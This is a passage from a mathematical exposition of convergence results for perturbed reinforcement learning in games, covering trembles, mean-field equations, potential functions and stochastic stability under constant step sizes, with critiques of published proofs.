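At a corner, an action j that agent i has abandoned has weight x_ij = 0. This weight grows at the rate λU_ij/m, which is positive because rewards are positive. So no corner is a rest point any more, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

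Close to an equilibrium, however, there is a new rest point. Take an agent with two actions, and let the others play their parts in the equilibrium. The agent earns a from the equilibrium action and b from the other one. Let z be the weight on the other action, which the agent plays with probability p = (1 − λ)z + λ/2. When it does, z rises by εb(1 − z), and otherwise z falls by εaz. On average,

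dz/dt = p·b·(1 − z) − (1 − p)·a·z.

If z and λ are both small, one can drop the terms that multiply one small number by another, which leaves

dz/dt ≈ bλ/2 − (a − b)z.

Trembles push z up at a constant rate, while the difference between the rewards pulls it down in proportion to z. The two forces balance at

z = bλ / (2(a − b)).

The other agents also tremble, but this changes a and b only by amounts proportional to λ, so it does not affect the formula at this level of accuracy.

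In the Typewriter game, an agent at (A, A) has a = 4 and b = 2, which gives z = λ/2. At (B, B) it has a = 3 and b = 2, which gives z = λ. With a tremble rate of 1%, the agents keep a weight of about 0.5% on the wrong action at (A, A) and about 1% at (B, B). Both rest points are stable, since z falls when it is above its rest value and rises when it is below.

At the mismatch (A, B), the same formula gives a negative weight. The row agent earns 2 from the action it is playing and would earn 3 from the other, so z would have to be −1.5λ. For the column agent, which could earn 4, z would have to be −λ. Since no strategy has negative weights, there is no rest point nearby. Both terms of dz/dt are positive, and the weight on the better action grows faster the larger it gets. Chasparis and colleagues prove more generally that, for a small enough λ, there is exactly one rest point close to each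 strict equilibrium, where any agent that changed its action alone would earn less, and none close to a corner that is not an equilibrium.

The word "strict" matters because when both actions earn the same reward (a = b), the equation becomes dz/dt = aλ(1/2 − z), and trembles slowly pull the agent toward playing each action half of the time (own calculation). When the rewards differ only slightly, λ has to be small compared with the difference for the agent to stay close to the corner.

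The size of the rewards matters too, since adding a constant to all of them leaves the average direction unchanged only when no agent trembles. For example, if every reward in the Typewriter game is lowered by one, the leftover weight at (A, A) falls from λ/2 to λ/4, because b drops from 2 to 1 while a − b stays at 2.

An absorbing state is one that a process never leaves. In 2025 Chasparis described trembles as eliminating the absorbing states that are not Nash equilibria. With a constant tremble rate, the learning process has no absorbing states at all. Agents occasionally leave equilibria too, but equilibria are special because the average motion leads back to them.

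### Trembling only near a corner

Constant trembling also affects play away from the corners, where agents do not need it. In the Typewriter game, the mixed equilibrium gives A a weight of 1/3, but a tremble rate of 1% moves the corresponding rest point to about 0.325 (own calculation). The shift is small, but the mean-field equation differs from the replicator equation everywhere, so known results about the replicator equation do not automatically carry over.

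Chasparis and Shamma had used a constant tremble rate in their work on networks. The 2011 paper replaced it with a rate that depends on how close the agent's strategy is to a pure one. Let M be the largest probability in agent i's strategy, and let β be a threshold slightly below 1. The agent trembles with probability

- 0, if M is below β, and
- λ · ((M − β)/(1 − β))², if M is β or more.

With β = 0.995, an agent whose most likely action has probability 0.99 never trembles. At 0.9975 it trembles at a quarter of the full rate, and it reaches the full rate λ only when it plays a pure strategy. The square in the formula for the rate makes it rise smoothly from zero, so the mean-field equation has no kinks.

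The economists James Bergin and Barton Lipman had earlier let the rate of random choices depend on the state of play. In the 2011 rule, each agent sets this rate using only its own strategy, which it already stores, so the rule is still payoff-based learning.

The agents now follow the replicator equation exactly unless one of them is close to a pure strategy, so the mixed equilibria stay where they were. For β close enough to 1 and λ small enough, Chasparis and colleagues show that the rest points are exactly these mixed equilibria and slightly shifted versions of the pure equilibria. The step size also no longer has to be matched to the game's rewards, which was the paper's main reason for adding trembles. It is harder to work out where the agents end up given these rest points, which still include the mixed equilibria.

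For example, the paper solves the mean-field equation for the Typewriter game with β = 0.995 and λ = 0.001, starting exactly at the mismatch (B, A). The solution would stay there forever without trembles, but with them it reaches a strict equilibrium within the 20 units of time plotted.

The paper gives this equilibrium as (B, B), but its printed equation leads to (A, A) (own calculation). At (B, A), the row agent gains 2 by switching to A, while the column agent gains only 1 by switching to B. The row agent's weight on A passes 50% after a little under four units of time, when the column agent's weight on B is still about 1%. From then on the column agent does better with A and returns to it. The game is symmetric, so (A, B) also leads to (A, A). The label may be a slip, and it does not affect the paper's point that agents can escape a mismatch.

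A more important difference is that a pair of agents can take longer than this solution to leave the mismatch. One unit of time is the number of rounds in which the step sizes add up to 1, or 100 rounds if ε is 0.01, so the solution would leave the mismatch in about 400 rounds. With λ = 0.001, however, two agents with pure strategies wait 1,000 rounds on average before either of them trembles onto its other action. The equation spreads the effect of rare trembles evenly over time, so it describes the agents well only if trembles are frequent enough relative to the step size.

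*Nonconvergence to saddle boundary points under perturbed reinforcement learning* (Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, 2015) developed the approach further to study random mutations, the evolutionary term for trembles, in reinforcement learning. Chasparis's 2017 analysis returned to a constant tremble rate, which is simpler, and used a proof that does not depend on the mean-field equation.

### What trembling costs

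An agent at a strict equilibrium plays its worse action a little more often than it trembles onto it, because each tremble also leaves some weight behind. With two actions, the total probability is z + λ/2, or aλ/(2(a − b)). Each time it happens, the agent loses a − b. The average loss per round is the product of the two,

aλ/2,

and the difference between the rewards has cancelled out. An agent that loses more from its worse action also returns to it less often. With m actions, the same calculation gives aλ(m − 1)/m (own calculation).

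An agent's own trembling therefore reduces its equilibrium reward by at most a share λ. The loss is proportional to the whole reward, not to the difference in reward between actions, which is another reason to avoid adding a larger constant to the rewards than necessary. If every reward in the Typewriter game were higher by four, each agent at (A, A) would lose twice as much from its own trembles, although A's advantage over B would be the same.

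The trembles of the other agents add to this loss. The table gives the average loss per agent per round in the two example games, and the loss as a share of the equilibrium reward when λ is 1% (own calculation).

| Equilibrium | Loss from own trembles | Loss from partner's trembles | Share of reward at λ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter (A, A) | 2λ | 2λ | 1% |
| Typewriter (B, B) | 1.5λ | 1.5λ | 1% |
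| Stag Hunt (A, A) | 2.5λ | 5λ | 1.5% |
| Stag Hunt (B, B) | 2λ | 0.67λ | 0.7% |

In the Stag Hunt, trembling reduces the reward by more than twice as large a fraction at (A, A) as at (B, B). An agent at (A, A) loses 4 whenever its partner plays B, and its partner does so more often than it would play A at (B, B). But a partner's tremble can also help, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent gains when its partner trembles and cooperates.

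The loss in a single round can be much larger when many agents depend on each other. In the six-node network, the best outcome is a ring in which every node opens one link and earns 4.5, for a total of 27. If one node drops its link for a round, information stops flowing past it, and the total falls to 12.5. With the simulation's tremble rate of 0.005, such interruptions and the leftover weights reduce the network's average reward by about 1% (own calculation).

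A tremble in any given round becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. With 100 agents and a tremble rate of λ = 0.005, at least one agent trembles in 39% of rounds (own calculation). If a single deviation spoils the outcome for everyone, the designer has to lower λ roughly in proportion to the number of agents, and the agents then stay longer at a bad profile before one of them trembles and tries another action.

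## Why is convergence hard to prove when every agent is learning?

A single agent learning in an environment that never changes gives the better action more probability, on average, in every round. But when several agents learn at once, each agent's better action can change as the others learn, so a proof has to track all their strategies together. For years, researchers could do this only for games with special structure.

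### One learner and two learners

Suppose a single agent has two actions that earn a and b on average, with a > b. Let p be its probability of playing the better one. Without trembles, the replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b).

The right-hand side is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so on average the agent always moves toward the better action. The odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^(a−b) per unit of time, or about sevenfold when the rewards are 4 and 2. Bad luck can still lock the agent into the worse action.

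With two agents, each one's expected rewards depend on the other's strategy:

dx_1j/dt = x_1j [ Σ_k x_2k u_1(j, k) − Σ_l Σ_k x_1l x_2k u_1(l, k) ]

dx_2k/dt = x_2k [ Σ_j x_1j u_2(j, k) − Σ_j Σ_l x_1j x_2l u_2(j, l) ]

In each line, the single sum is what an action earns against the partner's current strategy, and the double sum is the agent's average reward. Neither line can be solved without the other. According to Chasparis, the convergence analysis is complicated because the reward for the same action changes as the partner's strategy changes.

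In the Typewriter game, let p be the row agent's probability of playing A and q the column agent's. The equations reduce to

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 1) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3p − 1).

Action A is better for the row agent only while q, the column agent's probability of playing A, is above 1/3. Suppose the row agent starts with probability p = 0.6 of playing A and the column agent starts at q = 0.2. At first p falls to about 0.55, while q rises because the row agent plays A often. Once q passes 1/3, p rises too, and both agents end up at (A, A). If the column agent starts at q = 0.1 instead, p falls below 1/3 before q has risen far enough, and both end up at (B, B). When p starts at 0.6, the starting value of q that separates the two outcomes is q ≈ 0.126 (own calculation).

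### Following the average

The standard tool for such problems is the ODE method, which uses an ordinary differential equation (ODE). It belongs to the theory of stochastic approximation, which *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) describes as the study of algorithms that update a vector step by step using random data. The method applies to learning automata with a shrinking step size ε(k).

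1. Split each update into its average and the rest:

   x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + ε(k) · [g_i(x(k)) + ξ_i(k)].

Each agent's update splits into an average part, g_i(x), and noise, ξ_i(k). The average part is the expected value, given everyone's current strategies, of the reward times the gap between the chosen action and the agent's strategy. The noise is whatever remains, and it averages zero. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the agents can travel any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise eventually dies out. If a round with step size ε(k) counts as ε(k) units of time, the strategies follow the solutions of dx/dt = g(x) more and more closely as the rounds go by. The next step is to work out where those solutions go.

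The table shows the split for the row agent in the Typewriter game when both agents are at (0.5, 0.5) (own calculation).

| Row plays | Column plays | Reward × gap | Average | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | +2 | +0.125 | +1.875 |
| A | B | +1 | +0.125 | +0.875 |
| B | A | −1 | +0.125 | −1.125 |
| B | B | −1.5 | +0.125 | −1.625 |

The noise is about ten times as large as the average in every row, yet the average determines the long-run behavior. With ε(k) = 1/(k + 1), the squares of all step sizes from round 100 onward add up to about 0.01, so the combined noise from those rounds is only about a tenth as large as the noise from a single full-sized step (own calculation). With a constant step size, the sum of the squares is infinite and the noise persists, so analyzing the limit requires a different method, based on Markov chains.

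The step sizes that Chasparis and colleagues used, 1/(k^ν + 1), meet both conditions. The earliest steps are so large that an update can produce a vector that is not a valid probability distribution, in which case the agent uses the nearest valid one. Because strategies are probabilities, the updated vector always stays bounded, which is another property that is often difficult to prove.

Shrinking steps make learning very slow. With ν = 1, agents would need about 270 million rounds to cover the 20 units of time in the 2011 paper's plot (own calculation).

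By the textbook theorem that the paper relies on, the strategies converge with probability one to an invariant set of the differential equation, meaning a set that solutions never leave. This alone rules nothing out, because the set of all possible strategies is itself invariant. The theorem also has a local part, which applies to a set that attracts all nearby solutions. If the strategies keep returning to a closed region from which solutions lead to that set, they converge to it. To use this part, one must first show that the strategies keep returning, which requires knowing how solutions behave everywhere.

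### A function that falls along every path

The usual way to get this global knowledge is to find a Lyapunov function, a smooth, non-negative function V of all the agents' strategies that falls along every solution of the equation, except at rest points, where it stays constant. Every solution therefore approaches the rest points, and none can circle back to where it started, because V would have to rise to its old value.

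A potential supplies such a function. Let F(x) be the expected value of the potential when all agents draw actions from their strategies. If one agent changes its strategy, F changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected reward. Every agent's learning therefore raises F, and the contributions add up:

dF/dt = Σ_i Σ_j x_ij (U_ij − ū_i)².

The inner sum is the variance that measures how much a lone learner improves. Other agents' learning can lower an agent's reward but not F. Subtracting F from its maximum gives a function that is never negative and always falls, as Lyapunov's method requires.

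In the Typewriter game, F is the expected common reward, 3pq − p − q + 3, and the formula becomes

dF/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 1)² + q(1 − q)(3p − 1)².

Each term is a square times a positive number. They are both zero only at the four corners and at the mixed equilibrium p = q = 1/3.

Bournez and Cohen (2009), in *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms*, extend the claim to ordinal potential games, where a change in one agent's action must move the potential in the same direction as that agent's payoff, but not necessarily by the same amount. Their proof assumes that this still holds in expectation when the other agents randomise, which is not always true. In the Stag Hunt, the values 3 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 at the mismatches form an ordinal potential. At p = q = 0.5 both agents drift toward B, since B earns 3.5 and A earns 3. The expected value of this potential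 falls there, although it rises closer to (A, A) (own calculation). The Stag Hunt also has an exact potential, for which the argument works, but the proof does not cover ordinal potential games in general.

### Games without such a function

In Matching Pennies, with rewards of 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, the equations are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p).

The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant along any solution, so every solution that starts inside the square, except the one resting at the centre, cycles around a closed loop (own calculation). No Lyapunov function can exist, because it would have to decrease all the way around the loop and still return to its starting value.

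The same objection applies to any larger game that contains such a cycle. In the weakly acyclic game with the third action C, agents who give C no probability are playing Matching Pennies, and their average motion runs in loops. A Lyapunov function would have to decrease all the way around each loop, which is impossible, so this game has none (own calculation). The method therefore fails here even though agents could leave the loops by playing C.

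Whether such a function exists can depend on the step size as well as the game. The Erev–Roth rule divides each agent's motion by its average reward. In Matching Pennies, this slows whichever agent is ahead, and the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) then rises along solutions, so the loops become spirals toward the mixed equilibrium (own calculation). This is consistent with Alan Beggs's proof in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* that, under the Erev–Roth rule, average payoffs in two-player games with a constant total converge to the value of the game. He also proved that when all agents use the rule, they stop playing dominated actions, and then any actions that become dominated as a result.

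Cycling does not necessarily lower the agents' payoffs. For a family of learning rules related to the replicator equation, Czechowski and Piliouras give conditions under which the agents' total payoff, averaged over time, is at least as high as at a Nash equilibrium. Cycling is still a problem for an engineer who needs a network to settle on one configuration.

### The 2011 theorem

The main result of Chasparis and colleagues makes these assumptions:

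- Every reward is positive, and the step size is 1/(k^ν + 1) with 1/2 < ν ≤ 1.
- Agents tremble only near a pure strategy, with β close enough to 1 and λ small enough.
- Without trembles, the mean-field equation has a Lyapunov function.
- Without trembles, the only rest points on the boundary of the strategy space are its corners, and the mixed equilibria keep some distance from the boundary.

Then, for some distance δ that depends on β and λ, the agents' strategies will, with probability one, come within δ of the rest points again and again and converge to an invariant set within that distance. The rest points are the mixed equilibria and the slightly shifted pure equilibria.

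The proof tracks V. Away from the rest points, V falls on average by at least a fixed multiple of ε(k) per round, up to a correction of order ε(k)². The step sizes add up to infinity, so V would eventually become negative if the agents stayed away from the rest points forever. V cannot be negative, so the agents must come back.

The version for potential games replaces the third assumption with the requirement that the game have a potential, a twice differentiable function whose gradient with respect to each agent's strategy is that agent's list of expected rewards. The paper's examples are games in which all agents receive the same reward and congestion games, in which agents choose among paths and each path's cost rises linearly with its number of users.

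The fourth assumption excludes more games than the paper suggests when it describes the assumption as true in all but trivial cases. Suppose the Typewriter players get a third layout C, which earns both of them 5 if they match on it and 2 if they don't. Two agents who never play C can still rest at the old mixture of A and B, with weights 1/3 and 2/3, which is on the boundary but not at a corner. The same happens in any game with three or more actions in which agents earn more by matching than by mismatching, whichever action they match on (own calculation).

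The printed proof also does not show that δ is small. V must fall everywhere outside the neighbourhood of the rest points, and the proof handles the corners by making δ so large that this neighbourhood contains a small region around every corner, equilibrium or not. In the Typewriter game such a neighbourhood covers the whole strategy space, which makes the theorem uninformative. However, a small δ is enough for this game. Trembles make V fall at the rate 5.5λ at both mismatches, so the neighbourhood need not include them (own calculation).

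### Ruling out mixed equilibria

Even with a small δ, the theorem doesn't rule out the agents ending up at a mixed equilibrium, since V is constant there too. In the Typewriter game, a solution that starts on the line dividing the two pure equilibria, for instance at p = 0.6 and q ≈ 0.126, goes to the mixed equilibrium. Bournez and Cohen cite a known result that no mixed equilibrium attracts all the solutions near it. But agents follow the equation only approximately, and a proof has to show that their noise does not keep them on the dividing line.

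The 2011 paper looks at what happens in a single round. For two agents with two actions and a common reward d_jk at each profile, the expected change in F is

ε Σ_i Σ_j x_ij (U_ij − ū_i)² + ε² p(1 − p)q(1 − q) · (d_11 − d_12 − d_21 + d_22) · (d_11² − d_12² − d_21² + d_22²).

The ε term is zero at the mixed equilibrium, so the ε² term determines the sign there. The ε² term arises because both agents move at the same time. When they match on A, each earns 4 and takes a large step toward A, but after a mismatch they take smaller steps in opposite directions. The paper's condition is that the ε² term is positive throughout a region around the mixed equilibrium.

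In the Typewriter game the two factors are 4 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 and 16 − 4 − 4 + 9 = 17. Both are positive, and near the mixed equilibrium F gains about 2.5ε² per round on average (own calculation). The condition therefore holds, so according to the paper the agents have zero probability of converging to the mixed equilibrium. If the other assumptions also hold and all pure equilibria are strict, the strategies converge with probability one to a slightly shifted pure equilibrium. Here that means (A, A) or (B, B), but the theorem does not give the probability of each.

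One step in this argument fails as printed. To show that agents leave the region around the mixed equilibrium, the paper uses a theorem that requires the guaranteed gains to sum to infinity over all rounds. But these gains are proportional to ε(k)², and the squared step sizes have a finite sum, which is also why the noise dies out. With ν = 1, the gains at the Typewriter game's mixed equilibrium total only about 0.025 from round 100 onward (own calculation). The argument would hold with a constant step size.

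The conclusion still holds for the Typewriter game, but it has to be proved another way. Close to the mixed equilibrium, the sum of the two agents' deviations from 1/3 grows at the rate 2/3 per unit of time, while the difference between the deviations shrinks at the same rate. Robin Pemantle's theorem does not apply at corners, but it applies here because all four action profiles are possible and their updates push the strategies in every direction. Noise therefore moves the agents off the dividing line, and the average motion carries them away from it (own calculation). Hopkins and Posch proved that the Erev–Roth rule likewise converges with zero probability to any rest point that is unstable under the corrected replicator equation.

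The one-round calculation soon becomes unwieldy as the number of agents grows. With three agents, F contains products of three strategies, and with six, the simultaneous moves of 57 groups of two or more agents contribute to the change in F. The total must have the right sign near every mixed equilibrium, and finding these equilibria requires solving systems of polynomial equations. According to the 2011 paper, its two-by-two calculation extends to more actions and players in a similar manner, but Chasparis later called the condition practically infeasible to verify for games with more than two players.

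Pemantle's theorem may make the calculation unnecessary. Near a mixed equilibrium of a potential game at which every agent plays all its actions, the average motion has a real growth rate in each of several directions. These rates add up to zero because F never contains the product of two probabilities belonging to the same agent. So unless all the rates are zero, at least one is positive, and the agents have zero probability of converging to the equilibrium if it is isolated (own calculation). This argument doesn't cover equilibria in which some actions have probability zero, and it still requires a potential. It suggests that the need for a potential, rather than the second-order condition, is the real restriction.

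Bournez and Cohen avoid the second-order part by having all agents play in every round but letting only one, chosen at random, update its strategy. No two strategies then change together, so the part in ε² disappears. In potential games, F then improves on average in each round, apart from small corrections, until the agents are close to a rest point. From this they derive a bound on the expected time to reach an approximate equilibrium, inversely proportional to the accuracy required. Their method requires the agents to have some way of taking turns to update.

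### What learning-automata theory had proved

Earlier work on learning automata met the same obstacles. In their 1989 textbook, Narendra and Thathachar studied games in which all agents have identical interests and games in which one agent's gain is another's loss. They proved convergence in identical-interest games by showing absolute monotonicity, meaning that each agent's expected reward rises from one round to the next. The Typewriter game without trembles has this property because both parts of the formula for the change in F are positive away from the boundary. According to Chasparis, the property is hard to derive, which limited the proofs to small numbers of players and actions.

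Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar (1994), in *Decentralized learning of Nash equilibria in multi-person stochastic games with incomplete information*, studied games with random payoffs in which no player knows the payoff distribution or sees the others' moves. They proved that every stable rest point of their algorithm is a Nash equilibrium. They concluded that the algorithm always converges to a desirable solution in games with a common payoff and in relaxation labelling, a computer-vision problem of giving mutually consistent labels to the parts of an image.

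A theorem about stable rest points leaves open whether agents can also end up at unstable ones. Chasparis and colleagues object that the 1994 analysis uses a constant step size, does not describe the resulting long-run distribution and does not account for the unstable points on the boundary. Dividing the Typewriter rewards by 5 puts them between 0 and 1, as the earlier theory requires, but agents with a constant step size and no trembles can still lock into a mismatch. A guarantee that they always avoid this can therefore hold at most in the limit of ever smaller steps. Bournez and Cohen find the same fault in an earlier convergence theorem.

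Absorption at corners is a problem in games whose only equilibrium is mixed. *Solving Two Person Zero Sum Stochastic Games With Incomplete Information* (2021) notes that most learning automata used in games eventually commit to a single action, so they cannot reach such an equilibrium. Its algorithm uses automata with artificial barriers to prevent this.

### Corners that attract one agent and repel another

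At a mismatch in the Typewriter game, both agents would gain by switching. At many corners, only some agents would. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents might earn 3 at (A, A) and 2 at (B, B), while at a mismatch the agent playing B earns 4 and the one playing A earns 1. At (A, B), the row agent would gain by switching to B, but the column agent would lose by switching to A. The column agent's learning therefore pulls the pair toward the corner while the row agent's learning pushes it away, which makes the corner a saddle.

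The potential argument can fail at a saddle corner. This game has potential 0 at (A, A), 1 at the mismatches and 2 at (B, B). At (A, B), trembles move the row agent toward B, which raises the potential at the rate λ. They also move the column agent toward A, which lowers the potential at the faster rate 1.5λ, because the column agent earns 3 when it trembles to A while the row agent earns only 2 when it trembles to B. The potential therefore falls, and V rises, at a corner that is not an equilibrium (own calculation). Choosing another potential function cannot close the gap in the 2011 proof here, since all potentials for this game differ only by a constant.

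Chasparis and colleagues studied such saddle boundary points in 2015. They showed how trembles that depend on an agent's own strategy can exclude convergence to pure profiles that are not Nash equilibria. Their argument is local and considers only how a better reply gains weight near such a profile, so it needs no potential function and covers both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Typewriter game.

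We can know which corners the agents avoid without knowing where they go. In Matching Pennies every corner is a saddle, and agents who avoid all four may circle indefinitely. Chasparis observed in 2017 that a proof of global convergence still needed a monotonicity condition. In November 2025 he again listed a potential function and a condition on its derivatives as the requirements of this approach. He added that it is much easier to check a game for the coordination property, on which his constant-step results rely, than for a potential.

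## What can be proved when the step size stays constant?

If all rewards in a game are positive and agents tremble rarely enough, agents with a constant step size spend almost all of their time near pure action profiles. Chasparis proved this for any number of agents and actions, without assuming a potential function. The theorem does not identify these profiles, and they need not all be equilibria.

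A constant step size lets agents adapt when the game changes, but it also keeps their strategies from ever settling permanently. In the Typewriter game with ε = 0.1, an agent at (A, A) that trembles onto B raises its probability of playing B from 0 to 0.2, however many rounds have passed. One can still ask what share of the rounds the agents spend near each combination of strategies over a very long run.

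### The learning process as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Here the state is a pair (α, x), where α is the action profile the agents have just played and x is the strategies they now hold. The strategies and the tremble rate determine the probabilities of the next actions, the actions determine the rewards, and the rewards determine the new strategies. There are infinitely many possible states because the probabilities in a strategy vary continuously. In the six-node network game, with four actions per node, the strategies alone have 18 free dimensions.

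An invariant distribution of a Markov chain is a probability distribution over states that stays the same from one round to the next. For example, suppose a chain has two states and leaves the first with probability 1% per round and the second with probability 3%. If the chain is in the first state with probability 75%, then in the next round it moves from the first state to the second with probability 0.75%, and from the second to the first with the same probability. The distribution (75%, 25%) is therefore invariant, and the chain spends 75% of its rounds in the first state in the long run.

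Chasparis writes μ_λ for an invariant distribution of the learning process with tremble rate λ. At least one exists because the set of states is closed and bounded, and a small change in the present state changes the probabilities for the next round only slightly (the weak Feller property).

The process has infinitely many invariant distributions without trembles but only one with them. Without trembles, agents with pure strategies repeat their actions forever, so any way of dividing the probability among the four pure profiles of the Typewriter game is invariant. With trembles, if two copies of the process start from different strategies, there is a positive probability that all agents tremble onto the same actions in both copies for a long stretch of rounds. Each of these rounds multiplies the gap between an agent's strategies in the two copies by 1 − εu, and once the gaps are tiny, the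 copies will probably choose the same actions from then on. The starting point therefore has no effect on the long-run shares (own calculation).

In a pure strategy state, every agent puts probability one on the action it has just played. Each action profile has exactly one such state. Chasparis calls a state stochastically stable if its probability under μ_λ stays above some positive number as λ goes to zero. No pure strategy state meets this definition literally, because μ_λ gives each one probability zero. An agent that leaves a pure strategy never returns to it exactly, since each update moves it only part of the way back. The definition works if one uses the probability of a small neighbourhood of the state instead (own calculation).

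### The proof, step by step

The proof starts from the fact that, without trembles, the agents lock in to one profile with probability one, because their chance of locking in never falls below some positive number. The printed version of this lower bound is slightly too strong. It covers every state, but the chance that the agents keep repeating the actions they have just played is zero if an agent's last action has probability zero in its strategy. Play never produces such a state, because an action has probability at least εu just after an agent plays it. Counting from the next draw therefore repairs the proof (own calculation).

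Next, Chasparis separates the rounds in which nobody trembles from the rest. With n agents, at least one of them trembles with probability

d = 1 − (1 − λ)^n.

We call such a round a disturbance. When λ is small, a single agent trembles in nearly every disturbance. The table gives the share of disturbances in which two or more agents tremble (own calculation).

| Agents | λ = 1% | λ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
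| 2 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 42% | 4.9% |

For any number of agents, this share goes to zero as λ does, but the more agents there are, the smaller λ must be for simultaneous trembles to be negligible.

The central step links the long-run distribution to what happens after a disturbance. Pick a very late round and look back to the most recent disturbance. It happened t rounds earlier with probability d(1 − d)^t, and just before it the state had the distribution μ_λ. Let P stand for the effect of one round without trembles on the distribution of the state, and Q_λ for the effect of one disturbance. Then

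μ_λ = Σ_{t≥0} d(1 − d)^t · μ_λ Q_λ P^t.

Each term on the right represents starting from the long-run distribution, applying one disturbance and then running t quiet rounds. Chasparis derives the same equation algebraically.

Now let λ go to zero. The quiet stretches get longer, from 49 rounds on average for two agents with λ = 1% to about 500 rounds with λ = 0.1%. The agents settle on a profile long before the next disturbance, so P^t gives way to Π, the effect of running the process without trembles forever. The disturbance Q_λ gives way to Q, the tremble of exactly one agent. Any limit μ̂ of the distributions μ_λ must therefore satisfy

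μ̂ = μ̂QΠ.

In words, μ̂ does not change if one agent trembles and the process then settles.

Replacing P^t by Π is valid only if the process settles about equally fast from every state, because a disturbance can leave it in many different states. Chasparis takes this property from a general theorem about Markov chains. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma had already proved it directly in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (2011) for another rule, in which an agent repeats its action as long as the reward meets its aspiration level and otherwise may switch at random. Their argument also works for PLA, because the probability that the agents have not yet settled after t rounds falls exponentially with t, at a rate that does not depend on where they start (own calculation).

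The printed proof also contains a faulty argument that μ_λ has a limit. It would show that μ_λ converges to every invariant distribution of the process without trembles, which is impossible because there are infinitely many. The proof does not need this argument, since any sequence of distributions on a closed and bounded set has a limit point (own calculation).

### From infinitely many states to a finite chain

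Since the process always settles on a pure profile, μ̂ puts all its probability on the pure strategy states. A finite chain with one state for each action profile can therefore replace the infinite chain. In each move of the finite chain, a single agent trembles and the process then runs without trembles until it settles, either back on the old profile or on one that differs only in that agent's action. The finite chain has 4 states for the Typewriter game and 4,096 for the six-node network, where it can move from each state to 18 others.

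This reduction also removes the difficulty of many agents learning at once. When one agent trembles away from a pure strategy state, the others still have pure strategies, so they keep playing the same actions until another tremble occurs. Until then, the agent that trembled is choosing between two constant rewards, one for its old action and one for the action it trembled onto, because its other actions still have probability zero. The proof needs no potential function because no two agents ever have to learn at the same time (own calculation).

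The finite chain can get from any profile to any other by changing one agent's action at a time. Each of these moves has positive probability, because a tremble can land on any action and the agent may then repeat that action forever. A finite chain with this property has exactly one invariant distribution, π. All limits of μ_λ are therefore the same, and the main theorem of the paper (Theorem 3.1) follows:

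lim_{λ→0} μ_λ = Σ_s π_s δ_s.

The sum runs over the pure strategy states s, π_s is the share of state s in the finite chain, and δ_s is the distribution that puts all its probability on s.

### Why the rewards must be positive

Positive rewards ensure that each time an agent repeats an action, it gives less weight to its other actions. Suppose that in Matching Pennies a loss earns 0 instead of 1, and a win earns 2. At every profile, one of the two agents loses. While it keeps losing with the same action, its strategy and its probability of switching stay the same, so it is certain to switch eventually. If both agents start with mixed strategies, they never settle on one profile, and the first step of the proof fails. If an agent earns 0 at every profile, the theorem itself fails, since that agent keeps its initial mixed strategy (own calculation).

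This theorem does not depend on the size of the rewards, as long as εu stays below 1, so it still holds when there are small measurement errors. Chasparis points out that errors smaller than the smallest reward change how much an agent reinforces an action, but not whether it reinforces it. In that paper and in the August 2026 revision, he extends the theorem to the rule with an aspiration level. The state then also includes each agent's aspiration level, which at a pure strategy state equals the agent's reward, up to the size of the errors.

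Both papers wrongly describe the process as strong Feller, which would mean that the probability of reaching any given set of states changes continuously with the present state. An agent with a pure strategy keeps exactly that strategy in any round in which it repeats its action, but an agent whose strategy is only very close to pure never reaches the pure one. The probability of being exactly pure in the next round therefore drops from nearly 1 to 0 as soon as the present strategy is not exactly pure (own calculation). Chasparis and colleagues had criticised an earlier analysis of aspiration learning by other researchers for wrongly assuming the same property. The mistake does no harm here, because the weak Feller property is enough for an invariant distribution to exist.

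### No long-run time near mixed profiles

The theorem holds for every game with positive rewards and any number of agents and actions. It concerns the long-run share of rounds that the agents spend in a region of the state space whose boundary does not pass through a pure strategy state. (The papers print this condition the wrong way round.) As λ goes to zero, this share tends to the sum of π_s over the pure strategy states inside the region. The limit is therefore zero for a region that contains no pure strategy state, even if it contains a mixed Nash equilibrium.

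For the Typewriter game, the proof with shrinking steps needed a potential function and a separate argument to show that agents do not stay near the mixed equilibrium. With a constant step size, the noise does not shrink to zero. At the mixed equilibrium with ε = 0.1, each agent's probability of playing A changes between rounds with a standard deviation of about 0.13 (own calculation). Agents stay there longer when ε is smaller, but for any fixed ε they eventually leave and settle on a pure profile.

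After that, they are away from pure profiles only in the rounds that follow a tremble. If an agent at (A, A) trembles onto B and then returns to A, the probability of B takes six rounds to fall back below 1%, or longer if the agent plays B again in the meantime. Such trembles happen about once in 100 rounds if λ = 1% and once in 1,000 rounds if λ = 0.1%, so the time away from the pure profile shrinks in proportion to λ (own calculation).

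The theorem also applies to Matching Pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. Suppose a win earns 2 and a loss earns 1. By symmetry, play spends a quarter of the time in each of the four pure profiles in the long run. Each agent therefore plays heads half of the time and earns 1.5 per round on average, exactly as at the mixed equilibrium. But the agents do not randomise from round to round. One of them wins for a long stretch with the same action, until a tremble changes the profile and the other starts to win (own calculation). An opponent who saw the last few rounds could therefore predict the next one almost perfectly, even though the averages match equilibrium play.

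### Pure profiles that are not equilibria

Agents can lock into any profile, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has four pure strategy states but only one equilibrium.

| Profile | Rewards (row, column) | Agents who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 3, 3 | both |
| (A, B) | 1, 4 | row |
| (B, A) | 4, 1 | column |
| (B, B) | 2, 2 | neither |

Until somebody trembles, agents with pure strategies stay at (A, A) just as permanently as at (B, B).

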